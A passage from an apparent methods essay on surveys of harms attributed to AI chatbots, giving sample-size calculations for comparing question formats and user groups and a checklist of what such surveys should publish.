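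Researchers also need to include people who use AI rarely or never, and randomise the two formats separately among them. Non-users can't blame a chatbot they don't use, so researchers can compare them with users only on events from any cause. They can compare light users with heavy users on both those events and the events people blame on a chatbot.

To sort people into these groups, researchers could ask about AI use in a separate questionnaire some weeks earlier, among questions about other technology. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* has a suitable scale, on which people rate how often they use each of 13 AI platforms, from 1 (never) to 8 (several times a day). The highest rating is a better guide than the average, because someone who uses only ChatGPT, several times a day, would average 1.5, between "never" and "less than once per month". A heavy user could be anyone who uses at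 least one platform daily, and a light user anyone who uses none more than once a month.

The table gives the number of people needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, using the same formula as the earlier comparison of two chatbots. All the rates are assumptions.

| Comparison | Assumed rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Open question and list, harms blamed on a chatbot | 5% and 15% | 140 |
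| The same, if harms are rarer and the effect smaller | 3% and 6% | 750 |
| Light and heavy users, harms blamed on a chatbot, list only | 9% and 15% | 460 |
| Non-users and heavy users, events from any cause, list only | 55% and 60% | 1,500 |
| Whether the format changes the gap between light and heavy users | A gap of 2 points (3% and 5%) with the open question, and of 6 points (9% and 15%) with the list | 1,400 in each of four groups |

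A study could detect a format effect as large as the one in the first row with 280 people in all. Testing whether the format distorts comparisons between groups would take about 5,600, because the study would have to estimate the gap between groups under each format and then the difference between those two gaps. A team that can recruit only 1,500 people should test the format effect among heavy users and leave the comparison of gaps to a larger study.

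These figures are for usable questionnaires. If researchers had to discard 21% of all questionnaires, as Hobbs and colleagues did, they would need to recruit about 180 people per group instead of 140, and 950 instead of 750.

To learn how AI affects people, researchers would have to randomise its use, as Zhao and colleagues did, because randomising the format wouldn't make heavy and light users alike.

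### What every AI harm survey should publish

In *Adverse effects*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical research, Peryer, Golder and colleagues (2024) warn that common, trivial events can mask rare, serious ones in a combined total. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users of each of two chatbots report some harm. The totals would be identical even if nine users of one chatbot had thoughts of hurting themselves and only one user of the other did.

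Journal articles often leave out such detail. Peryer and colleagues describe a study of orlistat, an obesity drug, in which the articles included only 3% to 33% of the adverse events in the trials' full reports. Survey researchers can put their full results online at little cost, and every survey of harm from AI should publish:

- the complete questionnaire, with the invitation, the order of the questions and every answer option
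- how many people the researchers invited, how many answered, how many they excluded and why, and how often the participants used AI
- the period that the questions covered and the dates of the survey
- the number of people who reported at least one harm and the total number of reports, separately for open questions and lists
- the number of people who chose each answer to each item, including zeros, and not only averages or the top answers
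- rates at each level of severity, both for events from any cause and for those blamed on AI, and who decided on the cause
- rates of AI behaviour, separately from rates of harm
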